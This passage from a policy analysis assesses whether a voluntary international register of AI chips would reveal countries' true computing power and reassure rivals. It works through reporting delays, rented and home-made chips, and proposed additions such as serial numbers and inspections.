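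Even an honest and complete report would soon be out of date. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If few chips are retired, a country's total will tend to grow at about the same rate. On the UN register's timetable, a chip report would list what a country had at the end of December and be due at the end of May. By then the country would have 2^(5/9) ≈ 1.5 times as much computing power as it reported. Just before the next report was due, it would have 2^(17/9) ≈ 3.7 times as much, so the latest report would cover about 27% of its total. If countries reported every three months with no delay, the latest report would always cover at least about 79%.

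The number of chips would also be misleading without saying which model they were. Google develops its main chip, the TPU, with Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their combined computing power doubled because the newer ones were more powerful. China and Russia have left the model out of their reports on arms exports for 30 years. If governments did the same with chips, even the direction of a military balance could be unclear.

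A voluntary report from China would probably reveal less than two-thirds of its computing power. If inspectors or leaked records later showed that a report had covered at least 80%, smuggled and rented chips would have mattered less than they now seem to.

### An invented case

Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each use 100,000 H100-equivalents. A imports all of its chips. B imports half, makes some at home and rents the rest from data centres in a third country, C. Both report 80% of their imports.

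| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Made at home | 0 | 30,000 |
| Rented in C | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reported | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of total reported | 80% | 40% |

A and B are equally strong, but the reports make A look twice as strong. If A's government believes the figures, it may feel safe for a while. But it would probably stop trusting B once its spies found the chips missing from the reports, even though B had reported its imports as completely as A had.

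Better reporting of imports would not solve this. Even if B and its suppliers declared every imported chip, A would see only 50,000. The 20,000 chips that B rents might appear as well, but under C's name.

A more careful government would try to correct the figure. If A knows that B reports 80% of its imports, it can calculate that B imported 40,000 / 0.8 = 50,000 chips. But home-made and rented chips could make up anywhere from none to, say, 60% of B's total, so that total could be anywhere from 50,000 to 50,000 / 0.4 = 125,000. If independent trackers could narrow that share to between 40% and 60%, the range would shrink to between 83,000 and 125,000. In this example, the trackers would reduce A's uncertainty more than B would by reporting the remaining 20% of its imports.

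The trend could be even more misleading than the level. Suppose that a year later B imports only 40,000 of its chips, makes 70,000 and rents 40,000. Its reported figure falls by 20%, from 40,000 to 32,000, and A might take this fall for restraint even though B's computing power has risen by half.

### Whether rivals would be reassured

A government that fears a rival's AI wants to know how the rival is using its chips, which a count of them would not reveal. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. They say 16 H100s could do 10^22, a hundredth of that limit, in about a week.

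1. Sixteen chips running for 168 hours provide 2,688 chip-hours.
2. A banned run needs a hundred times as much, or about 269,000 chip-hours.
3. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month.

The data centre could therefore do harmless work for 96% of the month and still reach the limit in the remaining 4%. Its entry in the register would be the same whether or not it reached the limit.

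Scher and Thiergart describe ways to check how operators use their chips. An operator could log all its work, and inspectors could rerun part of it in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, partly because no such data centre exists yet and partly because a determined government would try to disguise what it was doing. These checks go far beyond voluntary reporting, and the rivals would have to accept inspectors who might learn commercial and military secrets.

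The figures might also confirm a rival's fears. Epoch AI's correction implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. If five American companies owned 70% of that, they had about 14 million, roughly five times ChinaTalk's estimate for China. For Chinese planners, an accurate American report would add little to what Epoch AI had already published, but a planner who had expected a smaller gap would have an argument for buying more.

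A register might still give the two governments something definite to discuss. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which complicates any cooperation. But he thought dialogue could still be a confidence-building measure, according to VOA's article on the incident channel. So far, however, the agenda covers tests and accidents, on which both sides can cooperate without revealing how many chips they have.

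Unchecked reports would therefore probably do little to change either side's view of the other. The best evidence against this would be a planning document or an official's testimony showing that a government lowered its estimate of a rival after reading a chip report. If the two governments began to exchange chip figures in their dialogue, that would at least suggest they found the figures useful.

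### Whether anyone would buy fewer chips

Companies buy most AI chips, and they buy them to earn money and keep up with competitors. Even if the American and Chinese governments fully reassured each other, Google would still want chips to serve its customers and stay ahead of Microsoft. Reassurance is therefore less likely to restrain purchases of chips than of tanks, because a government that feels safer can cancel its own tank orders.

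Mandatory controls have also had limited success in restraining purchases. The United States bans many chip sales to China, yet smugglers may have supplied a third of China's computing power. Trump has also said that if the United States doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". If a supplier refused a sale out of embarrassment, the buyer could likewise turn to smugglers or make its own chips, and the refusal would have much less legal force than a ban.

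Reporting could reduce sales if it helped suppliers spot customers who resell their chips. Malaysia's trade minister said that some companies had rented space in data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. A public list might expose such a company, because its declared imports would exceed what its data centre could hold. But the more useful the register became for enforcing American export controls, the less willing China and its suppliers would be to report voluntarily. The register's designers would therefore have to choose between helping to enforce those controls and reassuring both sides.

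The expected effect on purchases is therefore close to zero. If a company or government cancelled a large order and cited the register as the reason, that would be evidence against this. Slower growth in sales would not count as evidence, because a recession, a shortage of electricity or disappointing AI products could also cause it.

### Which additions would help most

In the invented case, the most useful change would be to count all the computing power each country's government and companies use, not only their imports. If B also reported 80% of the chips it makes, A would see 64,000 of B's 100,000 chips. If the register also included 80% of the chips B rents, A would see 80,000, and the two rivals would correctly appear equal.

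The register would have to list rented chips by where the company using them is headquartered. The American rule already requires suppliers to keep records of whether a data centre has checked who owns or controls its customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An international register could use the same threshold of about 750 H100s, which would spare small customers the paperwork. But it would need to count a company's rentals across all its suppliers, or the company could avoid being reported by staying just under the threshold at each one.

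Serial numbers would probably help most with China, where smuggled chips may matter more than domestically made ones. Nvidia and other designers could report every chip they ship, along with its serial number and first buyer. A government that later found a smuggled chip would then know who had diverted it. So few companies design AI chips that a handful of them could supply records for most of the world, whereas the UN relies on dozens of governments. The records would not show where a smuggled chip is now, and a Chinese company that makes its own chips might not join.

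Inspections would make declarations more credible even if they covered only some sites. Suppose a country declares 50 data centres and gives false figures for five. Inspectors who visit ten at random have a 69% chance of reaching at least one of the five. These visits would not find undeclared sites, so inspectors would still need serial numbers, customs data or intelligence to detect those.

Some secrecy might be worth accepting in return for better data. An operator may refuse to publish its customers' names but agree to give them to an official who keeps them confidential. The analyst who spoke to The Straits Times recommended such a system for Malaysia. The record of the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that confidential reporting can quickly become common once governments allow it, and researchers can then no longer check the figures. Publishing national totals for each hardware model and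 exchanging the details privately would be a reasonable compromise, at least between governments willing to share such information.

The strongest incentive to report would be access to chips. Under the American rule, if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, its supplier has to assume that the data centre is breaking the rule. Silence is informative because an honest data centre can usually answer and loses its supply if it doesn't. Neither condition holds for the UN register. A chip register with this incentive wouldn't really be voluntary for countries that depend on American chips, and it would give China little reason to report, because China can't legally buy the best ones.

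Malaysia may provide an early test of several of these ideas. Its planned law covers only chips under American export controls, so the declarations would omit Huawei's chips. The government has not said whether it will ask for serial numbers or send inspectors. If it does neither and the first declarations still closely match Malaysia's import records, unchecked reports are more reliable than the arms register's record suggests. If there is a large gap, the next step would be to find out whether serial numbers can trace the missing chips.
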